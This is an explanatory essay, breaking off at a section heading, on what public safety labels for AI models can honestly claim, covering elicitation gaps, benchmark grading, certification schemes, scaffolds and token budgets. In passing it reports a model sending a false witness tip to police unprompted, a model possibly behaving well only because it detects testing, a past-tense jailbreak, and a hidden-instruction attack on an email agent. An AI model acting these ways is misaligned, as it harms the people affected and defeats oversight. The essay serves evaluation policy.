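# What a Public Safety Label on an AI Model Can Honestly Claim

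## Safety labels, model testing and the elicitation gap

A safety label is a public mark, seal or grade that tells non-specialists something about the safety of an AI model or product. For example, a company might sell schools a homework chatbot with a badge reading "safety tested" beside its name. A parent or purchasing officer glances at the badge and concludes that the chatbot is safe for pupils, but the badge literally means only that somebody ran some tests. It can honestly support the broader conclusion only if the tests covered the harms that parents care about. The testers must have used the version that the school bought, with the same settings, and tried hard enough to elicit harmful responses that a determined fifteen-year-old would not easily do better. They must also have run enough conversations to catch rare failures, in conditions roughly like those of a pupil using the chatbot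 in the evening. Finally, someone must have decided before the tests what result would have disqualified the chatbot from receiving the badge.

There were active proposals in late 2026 to certify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported that the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wants an approval system like the US Food and Drug Administration's. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called in Dublin on 14 October for a certification process. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed press reports that the three companies plan their own body, which would set standards for testing models before release and for certifying outside auditors.

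### Kinds of mark and the people behind them

Shoppers already know four kinds of label from other products. A pass/fail seal, like the Energy Star logo on a refrigerator, shows that the product met a threshold. A graded scale, like the European Union's A-to-G energy label, lets shoppers compare products. A disclosure panel, like the nutrition table on a packet of food, gives measurements and leaves the judgement to the reader. A warning, like the ones on cigarette packets, identifies a hazard.

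The homework chatbot could carry a seal, a grade, a panel or a warning. The seal might read "safety tested", and the grade might be a B for resisting requests for self-harm advice. The panel might list the share of harmful requests that the chatbot refused in each of several tests, with the date and the version. The warning might read "can give dangerous medical advice". A panel needs only an accurate record, and a warning needs a demonstrated hazard. Most of the difficulty lies with seals and top grades, because they amount to clearances.

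A safety label involves four parties. The scheme owner writes the label's rules and licenses its use, the assessor tests or audits products against those rules, the developer builds the product and wants the label, and the reader acts on it. A label is a certification mark if the scheme owner lets other firms put it on products that meet the owner's published standard. One organisation can hold several roles. A developer that designs its own label, runs its own tests and prints the result is scheme owner, assessor and developer at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes the AI field as still close to that position, with safety claims resting entirely on evaluations by developers or by assessors they choose.

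Using an outside assessor does not remove the problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, runs the tests and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so it has an interest in how buyers see the industry. Even if no one lies, the result is false assurance, meaning confidence that a mark creates in its readers but the evidence behind it does not justify. A two-word badge is too short to include what Desai says buyers need to know: who the assessor was, how well qualified they were, and which safeguards the tests covered or left out.

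### What the testers had in front of them

The word "chatbot" covers two different things. A model is the trained network. A system is a model together with its instructions, tools, filters and permissions, as people use it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. The homework company probably rents its model from a large laboratory, instructs it to give hints instead of answers, filters sexual content and switches on web search. A law firm may rent the same model and build a drafting tool on it. The two systems share a model but have little else in common that affects safety. Brinsa gives a sharper contrast between an assistant that drafts an email for a person to review and an agent with permission to send the email, open attachments and carry out instructions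 on connected systems.

A configuration is the exact model version, settings, tools and permissions under which the testers ran a test. One example is the March version with web search off and no memory of earlier chats. Switching search on creates a new configuration, even though the underlying network is unchanged. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with contributors from 13 countries, warns that results may depend substantially on such choices. It calls for evaluation reports to document the system version, the environment, the task, the criteria for success, how the testers tried to draw the behaviour out, and the assumptions that link what they saw to a real risk.

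Many configurations include a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps. One example is a loop in which the model writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Another part of the configuration is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write on a task, which serves as a measure of the computation it gets. A model limited to half a page of working may fail a problem that it would solve with fifty pages.

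Testers can look for a model's capabilities and its propensities. A capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get it to do it, and a propensity is what it tends to do in a given setting without being pushed. If a pupil wraps a request in a short story and the chatbot explains how to pick a lock, it has the capability. If it volunteers lock-picking tips when asked about the history of keys, that is a propensity. Brinsa recounts a real case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, was told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages and sent a false witness tip about an unsolved killing through a police form. Many systems with web access can fill in a form, but this case illustrates a propensity because nobody had asked the model for a false tip.

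Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full capability by prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. Sometimes rewording a prompt is enough. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which researchers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test showed and the capability that better elicitation would show. Suppose one team gets a model to solve two hacking exercises out of ten, and a second team with a better scaffold gets it to solve seven. The first team's gap was at least five exercises, and it may be larger, since a third team might get nine. Real gaps can be larger still. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points to a new scaffold that took one model from exploiting 5% of a set of software flaws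 to 71%. This is a problem for anyone awarding a label, because the gap can't be detected from the first team's results until somebody gets better ones.

### Why presence is easier to show than absence

A model has a dangerous capability if it succeeds on at least one relevant attempt, meaning any combination of prompt, tool, scaffold and token budget that some relevant person might use. It lacks the capability only if it fails on every such attempt. A single success therefore proves that the capability exists, but no number of failures proves that it is absent while some relevant attempts remain untried. For a model that accepts any text, the number of possible attempts is practically endless.

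A single observation can justify a warning label, but a clearance label requires a claim about all the attempts that matter, most of which testers will never make.

The single observation still has to be sound. A model can pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut or by luck, and Bengio and colleagues note that many models may have trained on the test questions. One success also doesn't show how often the model would succeed, or whether it would succeed in other settings. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set. Real tasks are not drawn from that set, so the model may do better or worse on them.

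Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base their account of evaluations on this asymmetry. Evaluations can show that a model can do at least a certain amount, and precautions must cover at least that much, but they cannot establish an upper limit because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a given round of elicitation brought out everything the model can do. Further training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model may let it succeed at a task it previously failed. A model that fails at a dangerous task but has several of the component skills may even learn the missing ones from material a user provides.

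On Barnett and Thiergart's account, a clearance can be honest only if it shrinks *A*. If the worry is misuse by people, only the attempts those people could make matter, and testers who are reliably better than them at drawing out bad behaviour can draw conclusions about all of those attempts. Testers can gain that advantage by working on a version without safety training, or by training the model further towards the dangerous task, while the public gets only the guarded version. This looks feasible for the homework chatbot and its pupils. It gets harder as the adversary improves, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can match a state's specialists, whose abilities are secret. The advantage mostly disappears when the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the network, because attackers then have the same model as the testers. In 2024 Barnett and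 Thiergart thought it extremely likely that current evaluations fell short even of the misuse standard.

When the concern is a system acting on its own, they see no way to shrink *A*. The limit is whatever the system can do, which may exceed anything its testers know how to draw out. The asymmetry holds for propensities too. A honeypot is a staged situation in which a model could do harm and apparently get away with it. A model that does the harm has shown a bad propensity, but one that declines has shown only that it declined that time, possibly because it could tell it was being tested.

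A failed attempt to elicit a capability is some evidence that the model lacks it, and the evidence is stronger if three skilled teams with generous budgets all fail than if one intern fails after an afternoon. Barnett and Thiergart can accept this, since they claim that a failed attempt is not strong evidence on its own. The disagreement is over how much confidence many failures together can justify, and here AI testing compares poorly with older industries. Engineers certify a bridge for loads that nobody has put on it because they have a well-tested theory of how steel behaves between the loads they did try. Bengio and colleagues write that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

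The *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees with Barnett and Thiergart, but in milder language. The report calls it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task, because performance depends so heavily on the examples and the prompt. It adds that the risks are not necessarily low when a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, finds none. It makes no policy recommendations and does not conclude, as Barnett and Thiergart do, that evaluations are a poor main support for safety. It also notes that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies sensibly treated inconclusive results as a reason for caution, whereas a clearance label would have presented the same evidence as good news.

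### Three ways a clean result can mislead

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the step where a test result usually becomes a claim of safety. Testers list the ways a model could cause harm, design stand-in tasks for them, try to get the model to do those tasks, and call for action if it succeeds. If it fails, people assume the model is safe to deploy. That assumption holds only if the list was complete, the tasks were good stand-ins and the testers tried hard enough. The paper argues that developers should publish and defend each of these points, and that otherwise nobody should infer anything beyond the specific tests.

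A gap in the list makes the label's coverage incomplete. Even once the coverage is settled, a clean result can still be wrong for three reasons, each of which needs its own fix.

A test can miss harmful answers because it runs too few trials. Models vary their answers from one run to the next, so a chatbot that gives a harmful answer in one of every thousand conversations has about a nine in ten chance of giving none in a test of one hundred. If pupils then hold a million conversations with it, about a thousand will contain a harmful answer. Running more trials solves this problem, and statisticians can calculate how many are needed.

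Too little elicitation can only make a model look less capable than it is, and repeating the same test doesn't correct the error. Running a clumsy prompt ten thousand times gives a very precise measurement of how the model responds to that clumsy prompt. Better elicitation takes skill, better tools, more computation and sometimes further training. No formula converts a count of failures into an estimate of what a better team would have found, so testers can only try harder and state how hard they tried.

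**Test conditions differ from conditions of use.** Testers ask single questions in English during office hours, while pupils hold long, rambling conversations, perhaps in another language or in distress. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as their more reliable counterparts. Tests can mislead in either direction. Bengio and colleagues also find that laboratory tests often overstate how useful a system will be in messy real work, while Barnett and Thiergart fear that such tests understate the harm it could do. These views are compatible because the first concerns ordinary performance and the second concerns the worst case.

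Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* that a stand-in task can support a clearance only if a model that fails it is also unable to do the dangerous thing itself. A model may write poor scam emails and still persuade a victim in a live chat, so failing the email test does not show that it cannot scam people. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. More trials or better prompts do not solve this problem if the setting is wrong, so testers have to make the test more like real use.

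The margin of error usually given with a test score reflects only the number of trials. An assessor who finds no harmful answers in ten thousand conversations can set a low upper limit on the failure rate in conversations of that kind. That limit does not cover a pupil who finds a better prompt or writes in a language the testers never tried.

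## Choosing what the mark covers: a developer's processes, a test score, a model or a product

The scheme owner has to decide what the mark will describe before anyone runs a test. For the homework chatbot, the mark could certify that the company behind it manages AI risks in an orderly way, or it could report a score on a published test. It could also cover the model the company rents, regardless of which product uses it, or the chatbot as schools buy it, including its hint-giving instructions, filter and web search. A process certificate or a model label can appear beside the chatbot's name even if nobody has checked the chatbot itself.

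### A developer's processes

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, a company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. The International Organization for Standardization publishes the standard but leaves audits to private certification bodies. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those bodies. In January 2026, the UK's accreditation service approved the British Standards Institution (BSI) as the first body under its scheme to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

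The certificate supports the claim that an auditor examined how the company runs its AI work and found that this met the standard, but it supports no claim about how a given model behaves. The homework company could record that its chatbot sometimes handles talk of self-harm badly, put a named manager in charge of the problem and pass its audit without the chatbot getting any better. MLCommons (2026), an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks, likewise criticizes the standard for covering procedure and governance without specifying the measurements that would show a model performing within acceptable risk. The gap is real, though MLCommons has an interest in pointing it out because it offers such measurements itself.

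Unlike a test result, a process certificate stays relevant when the company replaces one model with another. It also covers matters that never show up in a chatbot's answers, such as whether anyone reads the complaints. A school district signing a five-year contract has good reason to care about both. But it should check which part of the company the certificate covers, because the product on offer may come from another part. CEPA reports that Amazon's cloud division, Google and Microsoft hold the certificate for parts of their AI operations.

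### A score on a named test

The most developed public test of this kind is AILuminate, which MLCommons built with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that develops AI testing tools. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its first full version. Testers send a chatbot thousands of prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers. Other AI models judge the answers, and MLCommons converts the share of bad answers into a grade.

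The prompts cover twelve hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm. Another five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property. The remaining two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context. A hazard's name can suggest a broader test than the benchmark carries out. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines a violation in specialised advice mainly as financial, medical, legal or electoral advice without a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the things the benchmark does not cover. A chatbot that gives a pupil the wrong dose of paracetamol could therefore still do well in this category if it adds that it is not a doctor.

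MLCommons uses 12,000 hidden prompts in each language for the official test, with 1,000 for each hazard. It publishes another 12,000 for practice and asks developers not to train on them. Contractors wrote the prompts to imitate a naive or moderately knowledgeable user who is either malicious or vulnerable.

A group of language models tuned for this task decides whether each answer violates the written standard. To train them, MLCommons paid two companies to have people label sample answers. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided its label. People also check a small percentage of the models' judgements. MLCommons keeps the rule for combining those judgements secret so that developers can't tune their systems to it. It designed the group to miss as few violations as possible, so the group wrongly flags many acceptable answers.

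The score is the percentage of answers that the judge flags. For every grade except the highest, MLCommons divides that score by a reference score, which is the second-best score among chatbots with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. The table shows the rule for each grade and the results for two invented reference scores.

| Grade | Rule | If the reference scores 1% | If the reference scores 0.4% |
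|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers violate the standard | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score | Up to 0.5% | Up to 0.2% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score | 0.5% to 1.5% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference score | 1.5% to 3% | 0.6% to 1.2% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score | 3% or more | 1.2% or more |

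A chatbot with a score of 0.8% earns a Good in the third column and a Fair in the fourth, though the chatbot hasn't changed. Ghosh and colleagues intend expectations to rise for everybody as small open systems improve. But this makes a grade close to meaningless without its date and benchmark version. The scale would also give conflicting grades if the reference became very good. If the reference scored 0.05%, a chatbot scoring 0.1% would qualify as Excellent, but it would also meet the rule for Fair because it gives twice as many bad answers as the reference.

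A buyer can learn from a relative grade which of two chatbots better resisted the test prompts, but not whether either resisted them well enough, since that depends on who will use the chatbot and what harm a bad answer would do. MLCommons describes Good in one place as "a competitive level of safety" and in another as "the minimum acceptable level of safety". Only the first description fits how the grade is calculated. Yet Ghosh and colleagues want the top-level grade to help non-technical people answer questions like whether to buy a system, and a buyer making that decision wants to know whether the system is acceptably safe.

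A score of 0.5% means the model gave one bad answer for every 200 prompts written to provoke one. Pupils asking about photosynthesis would presumably see far fewer, so the score also can't be read as a rate of harm in ordinary use.

Ghosh and colleagues consider the judge's errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and they show that a result's error band can span several grades. When the judge wrongly flags safe answers, relative grades are affected less because the reference score is inflated too. The Excellent grade has an absolute threshold, so nothing offsets those errors. With 12,000 prompts, the limit is twelve flagged answers, and some of those could be the judge's mistakes. None of the fifteen systems in MLCommons' first public list, all from 2024, earned an Excellent.

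Each AILuminate test is a single prompt and a single answer, so the benchmark can't detect a chatbot that behaves well at first but gives in after repeated requests. It doesn't measure bias or usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every request could in principle earn an Excellent. It also leaves out expert attackers, who Ghosh and colleagues expect would get many more unsafe answers. In a side study by the testing company PRISM Eval, an adaptive method raised the success rate of prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of refinement. MLCommons has since released a draft jailbreak benchmark that measures how much systems deteriorate under attack, but it does not name the systems.

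A test score is the easiest of the four objects to state honestly, because other people can repeat the procedure and compare results. MLCommons has rules on how companies may publicise official results. In February 2026 it announced a risk label that would condense benchmark results for decision-makers and non-specialists. Condensing them will cause problems, because the exclusions are the first thing to be cut when a page of results has to fit on a badge.

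### The model

A mark on the model would carry over to every product that uses it. The economic case for marking the model is strong. Thousands of chatbots may use the same large model, and most of the firms selling them could not afford a serious test of its capabilities and would lack access to a version without safety training. A thorough test, paid for once, could serve every product built on the model.

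MIT Media Lab's *AI Nutrition Label* presents Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek as cereal packets and reports how each model does on factual accuracy, harmful bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other measures. The evidence comes from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, in which Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used an AI judge to score 48,540 simulated multi-turn conversations with ten models on 809 measures. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. When experts reviewed a sample, a majority agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases.

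In the same study, the ranking of models also changed with the user's age and with the weight given to each measure. One label for a model therefore can't serve both a parent and an office manager unless it lets them see how the total was reached. This label does so by linking scores to the underlying measures and transcripts. A smaller problem is that most people know ChatGPT and Gemini as apps, so a parent may take a label about the model as a verdict on the app when used with a child's account.

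A mark on a model doesn't cover what the seller adds to it, and those additions can change its grade. In MLCommons' list of 2024 grades, Mistral Large earned a Fair when testers used the developer's ordinary interface and a Good when a filter checked its output. The smaller Ministral 8B also moved from Fair to Good with a filter. A mark on either model could have shown only one of its two grades.

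*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a large controlled test of how much the scaffold matters. Gringras gave six leading models from early 2026 the same questions in four configurations. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it reasoned and called simple tools in a loop before answering. The third added a critic, the same model with different instructions, which reviewed the draft for unsafe, biased or false content. The fourth, called map-reduce, split each question into smaller tasks, had the model work on them separately and then combined the results. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses the right requests. Gringras registered the main design and hypotheses in advance, collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112 of them.

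On average, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe. The loop scored 75.1% and the critic 75.0%, both within the two-point margin that Gringras had set beforehand for practical equivalence. Map-reduce scored 68.6%.

Much of that drop seems to come from how the test works. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the scaffold broke them up, the answer options rarely reached the parts of the system doing the work, so those parts were answering a different kind of question. In a follow-up with 4,400 answers from five models, Gringras asked matched questions in both forms. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% with options and 53.3% without. On the bias benchmark, the figures were 94.3% and 99.2%. The two forms needed different scoring methods, so these gaps reflect the whole measuring procedure, not a change in the models. When Gringras kept the form fixed and used a scaffold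 that passed on the whole question, the results barely changed. Of 1,100 multiple-choice answers, 772 passed with the scaffold and 772 without it. For open-ended answers, the counts were 837 and 843.

This partly supports a model mark, because a firm that wraps a model in a conventional loop has some reason to expect similar answers to questions like these. But a scheme owner awards a label to one product, and averages hide large differences between products. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on the sycophancy questions, while Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same ones. Gringras concludes that testers need to test each configuration and warns against using a single combined safety score to decide on release. The study's estimate of such a score's reliability ranges from zero to 0.879, where one is perfect, which is too wide to be useful.

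The scaffold affects what a model can do more than how it answers questions. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on practical tasks such as searching the web and reading files, and found that the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault; with them included, the gap for the same model was 14 points. The scaffolds also had somewhat different tools. Even the smaller gap is much larger than the average effects Gringras found for the loop and the critic. A model label is therefore more reliable when it reports how the model answers loaded questions than when it reports what the model is unable to do.

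Gringras's study offers little evidence about permissions. The only tools in it were a calculator, a text search over the question and a scratchpad, and only about a quarter of the answers from the loop involved any tool call. No answer could delete a file or spend money. A scaffold that lets a model's output control a bank account can greatly change the risk, even if it barely changes what the model writes. The small average effects on what models write are therefore compatible with the argument from permissions, which concerns what happens to that writing afterwards.

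### The product as people use it

Product marks come closest to telling buyers what they want to know. Several organisations now offer them, but these organisations differ a good deal in the evidence they require.

UL Solutions, the American safety company best known for its mark on electrical goods, certifies AI products against a document called UL 3115. According to its *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, the standard ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation, while UL 3115 is used to assess whether a specific product is safe for its intended use. The UL 3115 criteria include data handling, documentation, accountability, transparency, and human control and oversight. UL Solutions (2026) announced the first certificates on 12 March 2026, for an energy-management system from Qcells and a smart-building platform called Omniconn.

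Two months later, in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said that it works entirely by document review and does no physical testing. In the same interview, Slone also spoke of testing how a system responds under different conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the first statement. The first statement deserves more weight because it specifically describes current practice. If it is accurate, a UL certificate covers a product but rests on the kind of evidence that supports a process certificate. Slone limits the certificate's claim to a particular version and use at a particular time, and says it doesn't mean that the technology is free of risk.

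AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a process that combines adversarial testing, in which testers attack the agent, with BSI's audit of the company's controls. Sensiba, another audit firm, begins by defining which product or agent it will assess. According to *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a page promoting a testing tool, the standard requires outside adversarial testing every quarter and restrictions on unsafe tool calls, the steps by which an agent acts on other software. The tool-call requirement would make no sense for a bare model, which has no tools to call. The definition of scope matters a great deal, because a company with ten agents may submit only the least risky one.

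Singapore separates testing from labelling and makes both voluntary. According to EDB, the country's economic development board, a draft Starter Kit put out for consultation tells companies how to test their own applications. FutureCIO lists the four risks it covers: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. For labelling, IMDA, the media and technology regulator, proposes an information card in its *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*. IMDA chose applications over models because consumers use AI through applications. The company that offers the chatbot writes the card, which should cover what the chatbot is for, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report problems. IMDA rules out empty statements such as "we take safety seriously", but a company may describe its safeguards in words and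 need not publish any scores. Nobody outside the company has to check the card, though its claims are modest and readers can hold the company to them.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, rates AI products by risk to children. It issues warnings as well as approvals, so it can publish a bad rating without the developer's consent. A certification scheme normally cannot, because a company that fails just does not receive the mark.

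CE marking is the only mark on this list with a basis in law. A manufacturer uses it to declare that a product meets European Union requirements, and the AI Act extends it to high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. CE marking is part of the rules for systems. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, developers of general-purpose models have other duties, such as keeping technical documentation, but their models carry no CE mark. A recruitment tool that ranks job applicants would need a CE mark even if the model inside it did not.

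Buyers will have to wait for the CE mark on high-risk AI systems. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed the rules for eight listed categories of these systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover is later, in August 2028. The postponement left the duties in place, including risk management, data governance and human oversight. For most of the eight categories, the provider assesses its own conformity, so even after the rules apply, the CE mark will often be a developer's statement about its own work.

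The main objection to product marks is cost. MLCommons treats a chatbot as a different system after any change to how it gets from prompt to answer, and by that standard a busy developer produces new systems every week. A scheme owner can reduce the cost by dividing the work. The model's developer is best placed to pay for capability tests. The seller can then supply those results with its application, and the assessor can concentrate on the instructions, filters, tools and permissions the seller added. IMDA already assumes a similar division in its guidelines. It asks model developers to pass information on and doesn't expect sellers to vouch for tests they cannot verify.

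### One model in two email products

Suppose two companies rent the same model. One sells an assistant that drafts email replies and waits for the user to press "send". The other sells an agent that reads the inbox, writes replies and sends them without waiting for approval. Suppose also that one in every thousand emails the model writes contains a serious mistake, such as a colleague's salary in a message to a client. Over 100,000 emails, each product generates about a hundred of these mistakes. If the assistant's users catch 95 of them, five go out, while the agent sends all hundred. Because the model is the same, this gap comes from the agent's permission to send emails without approval. It narrows if the assistant's users stop reading the drafts, as busy people do.

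The agent is also a better target for attackers. A stranger can send it a message with hidden instructions to reply with last month's invoices. If the model follows the instructions, the agent sends the stranger the invoices, whereas the drafting assistant only shows its user an odd draft.

Both companies could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A competent risk assessment at the second company would have recorded the danger of unsupervised sending, but the buyer sees only the certificate, which looks the same for both. A model label would also be the same for both, since they use the same model.

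AILuminate comes a little closer to distinguishing the two products, because MLCommons' definition treats them as different systems that need separate tests. But the testers would still send each one a prompt and grade the text it returned, and a message disclosing a salary reads the same whether or not a person will check it. Unless the companies used different instructions or filters, the grades would probably match.

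Only a product mark can distinguish the agent from the assistant, and only if its criteria cover permissions. The AIUC-1 requirement on unsafe tool calls applies directly to the agent, which has a tool for sending email, and hardly at all to an assistant without one. An assessor working to UL 3115 would judge two intended uses with different degrees of human control. IMDA tells companies to consider whether a chatbot answers questions or takes actions on the user's behalf. CE marking would probably not help, because general office email is not among the high-risk categories.

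Even so, a buyer may miss a difference that an assessor can see. The agent could have sensible limits on what it sends, pass its assessment and display the same seal as the drafting assistant. For buyers to tell the two apart in a shop or a tender, the label would have to show the permission beside the seal, in words as plain as "sends email without asking you".

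## Testing what a model can do and stating how hard the testers tried

Suppose a scheme owner wants to know whether the homework chatbot could help a pupil break into the school's records system. The assessor first has to decide who the attacker is, which tasks will stand in for the break-in, what scaffold to put around the model and how many tokens it may use. The assessor also decides how many attempts to allow, whether to tell the model when an attempt has worked, whether to switch off its refusals and whether to train it further. Any of these choices can turn a failure into a success, so a report that the testers found nothing is of little use to a reader who doesn't know all of them.

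### The assumed attacker and the tasks

A pupil with an ordinary account and a few free evenings is a very different attacker from a criminal group that writes its own tools. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the UK government's AI testers compare attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing power. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, similarly calls for tests that come close to extracting everything the assumed attacker could. These tests use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If the company plans to release the weights, the tests also include further training.

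The assessor can't attack a real school, so practice servers have to stand in for one. Their difficulty matters, because a model that fails fifty very hard break-ins might still get into a school server that nobody has updated for years. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside assessors to write down what each test measures and how that relates to the question they want answered. It also warns that a test can overstate a model's ability, for example if the model looked up the answer online or found a solution file left on the test machine. Assessors therefore need to read the records of successful runs as well as failed ones.

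### The scaffold

In Starace's comparison of three scaffolds, the choice of scaffold mattered less for stronger models on the easier tasks but not on the harder ones. Starace had predicted before running the comparison that the scaffold would matter less as models improve. On the easier tasks, with attempts spoiled by a software fault excluded, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for the stronger Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three. On the harder tasks, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus solved 56% of the harder tasks with a plain loop of reasoning and acting, and 84% when separate roles planned the work, carried it out and reviewed it. Part of that difference may come from the plain loop's different tools.

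A scaffold that works best for one model may not help another, so an assessor can't just copy it. The three-role design clearly helped the Anthropic models on harder tasks, but the gains for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were too small to distinguish from chance. More tool calls don't necessarily mean better elicitation. On the harder tasks, the plain loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt and the three-role design about 9, yet the three-role design scored higher with every model. Starace suggests trying at least one alternative scaffold, which is an easy way to check whether a result depends on the original choice.

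Earlier work also found large gaps of this kind. Starace cites 2025 work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, scored 33% on a set of software repairs with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. The AI Security Institute cites research suggesting that elicitation techniques can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computation.

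### The token budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of how the token budget affects results. The team, most of whom work at the AI Security Institute, ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold. The limit for each run was 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could continue. The team also reused results from two sets of hacking tasks, which brought the total to twelve models.

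The table compares scores at the usual published budget with scores at the largest budget tested. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. McFadyen and colleagues did not include the hacking tasks in this comparison.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Largest budget | Average gain | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Most of the newer ones |
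| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | One of six, or two with feedback |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Three of six |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| Capture-the-flag hacking tasks | Not given | 50 million | Not given | All ten |
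| The Last Ones (a simulated network attack) | Not given | 100 million | Not given | Three of five |

The last column depends on how fast the score was still rising at the end of the test. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the budget from the score at the full budget, then divide by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301). This gives the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a gain below one point as a plateau.

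Some of these gains are less certain than they look. FrontierMath had only twelve tasks, so each was worth more than eight points, and the average gain was less than one and a half tasks. Models also differed widely in how much they gained. The small gains on the two software benchmarks don't show that a small budget is enough, because the comparison starts from budgets that are already large.

The hacking results matter most for a label about break-ins. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, so a score from a smaller budget understates what they can do. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, the oldest and newest of the five models leveled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed a large share of the steps. A plateau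 is therefore reassuring only if the score is low, and even then a different scaffold might raise it. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound.

They also found that newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks they checked, counting a task as solved only if a model succeeded in at least two runs. On several benchmarks, the improvement was greatest for the harder tasks. A scheme owner who keeps the same token budget every year to make grades comparable may therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last. It would be safer to test old and new models over the same wide range of budgets and publish the scores at every budget tested.

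### Attempts and feedback

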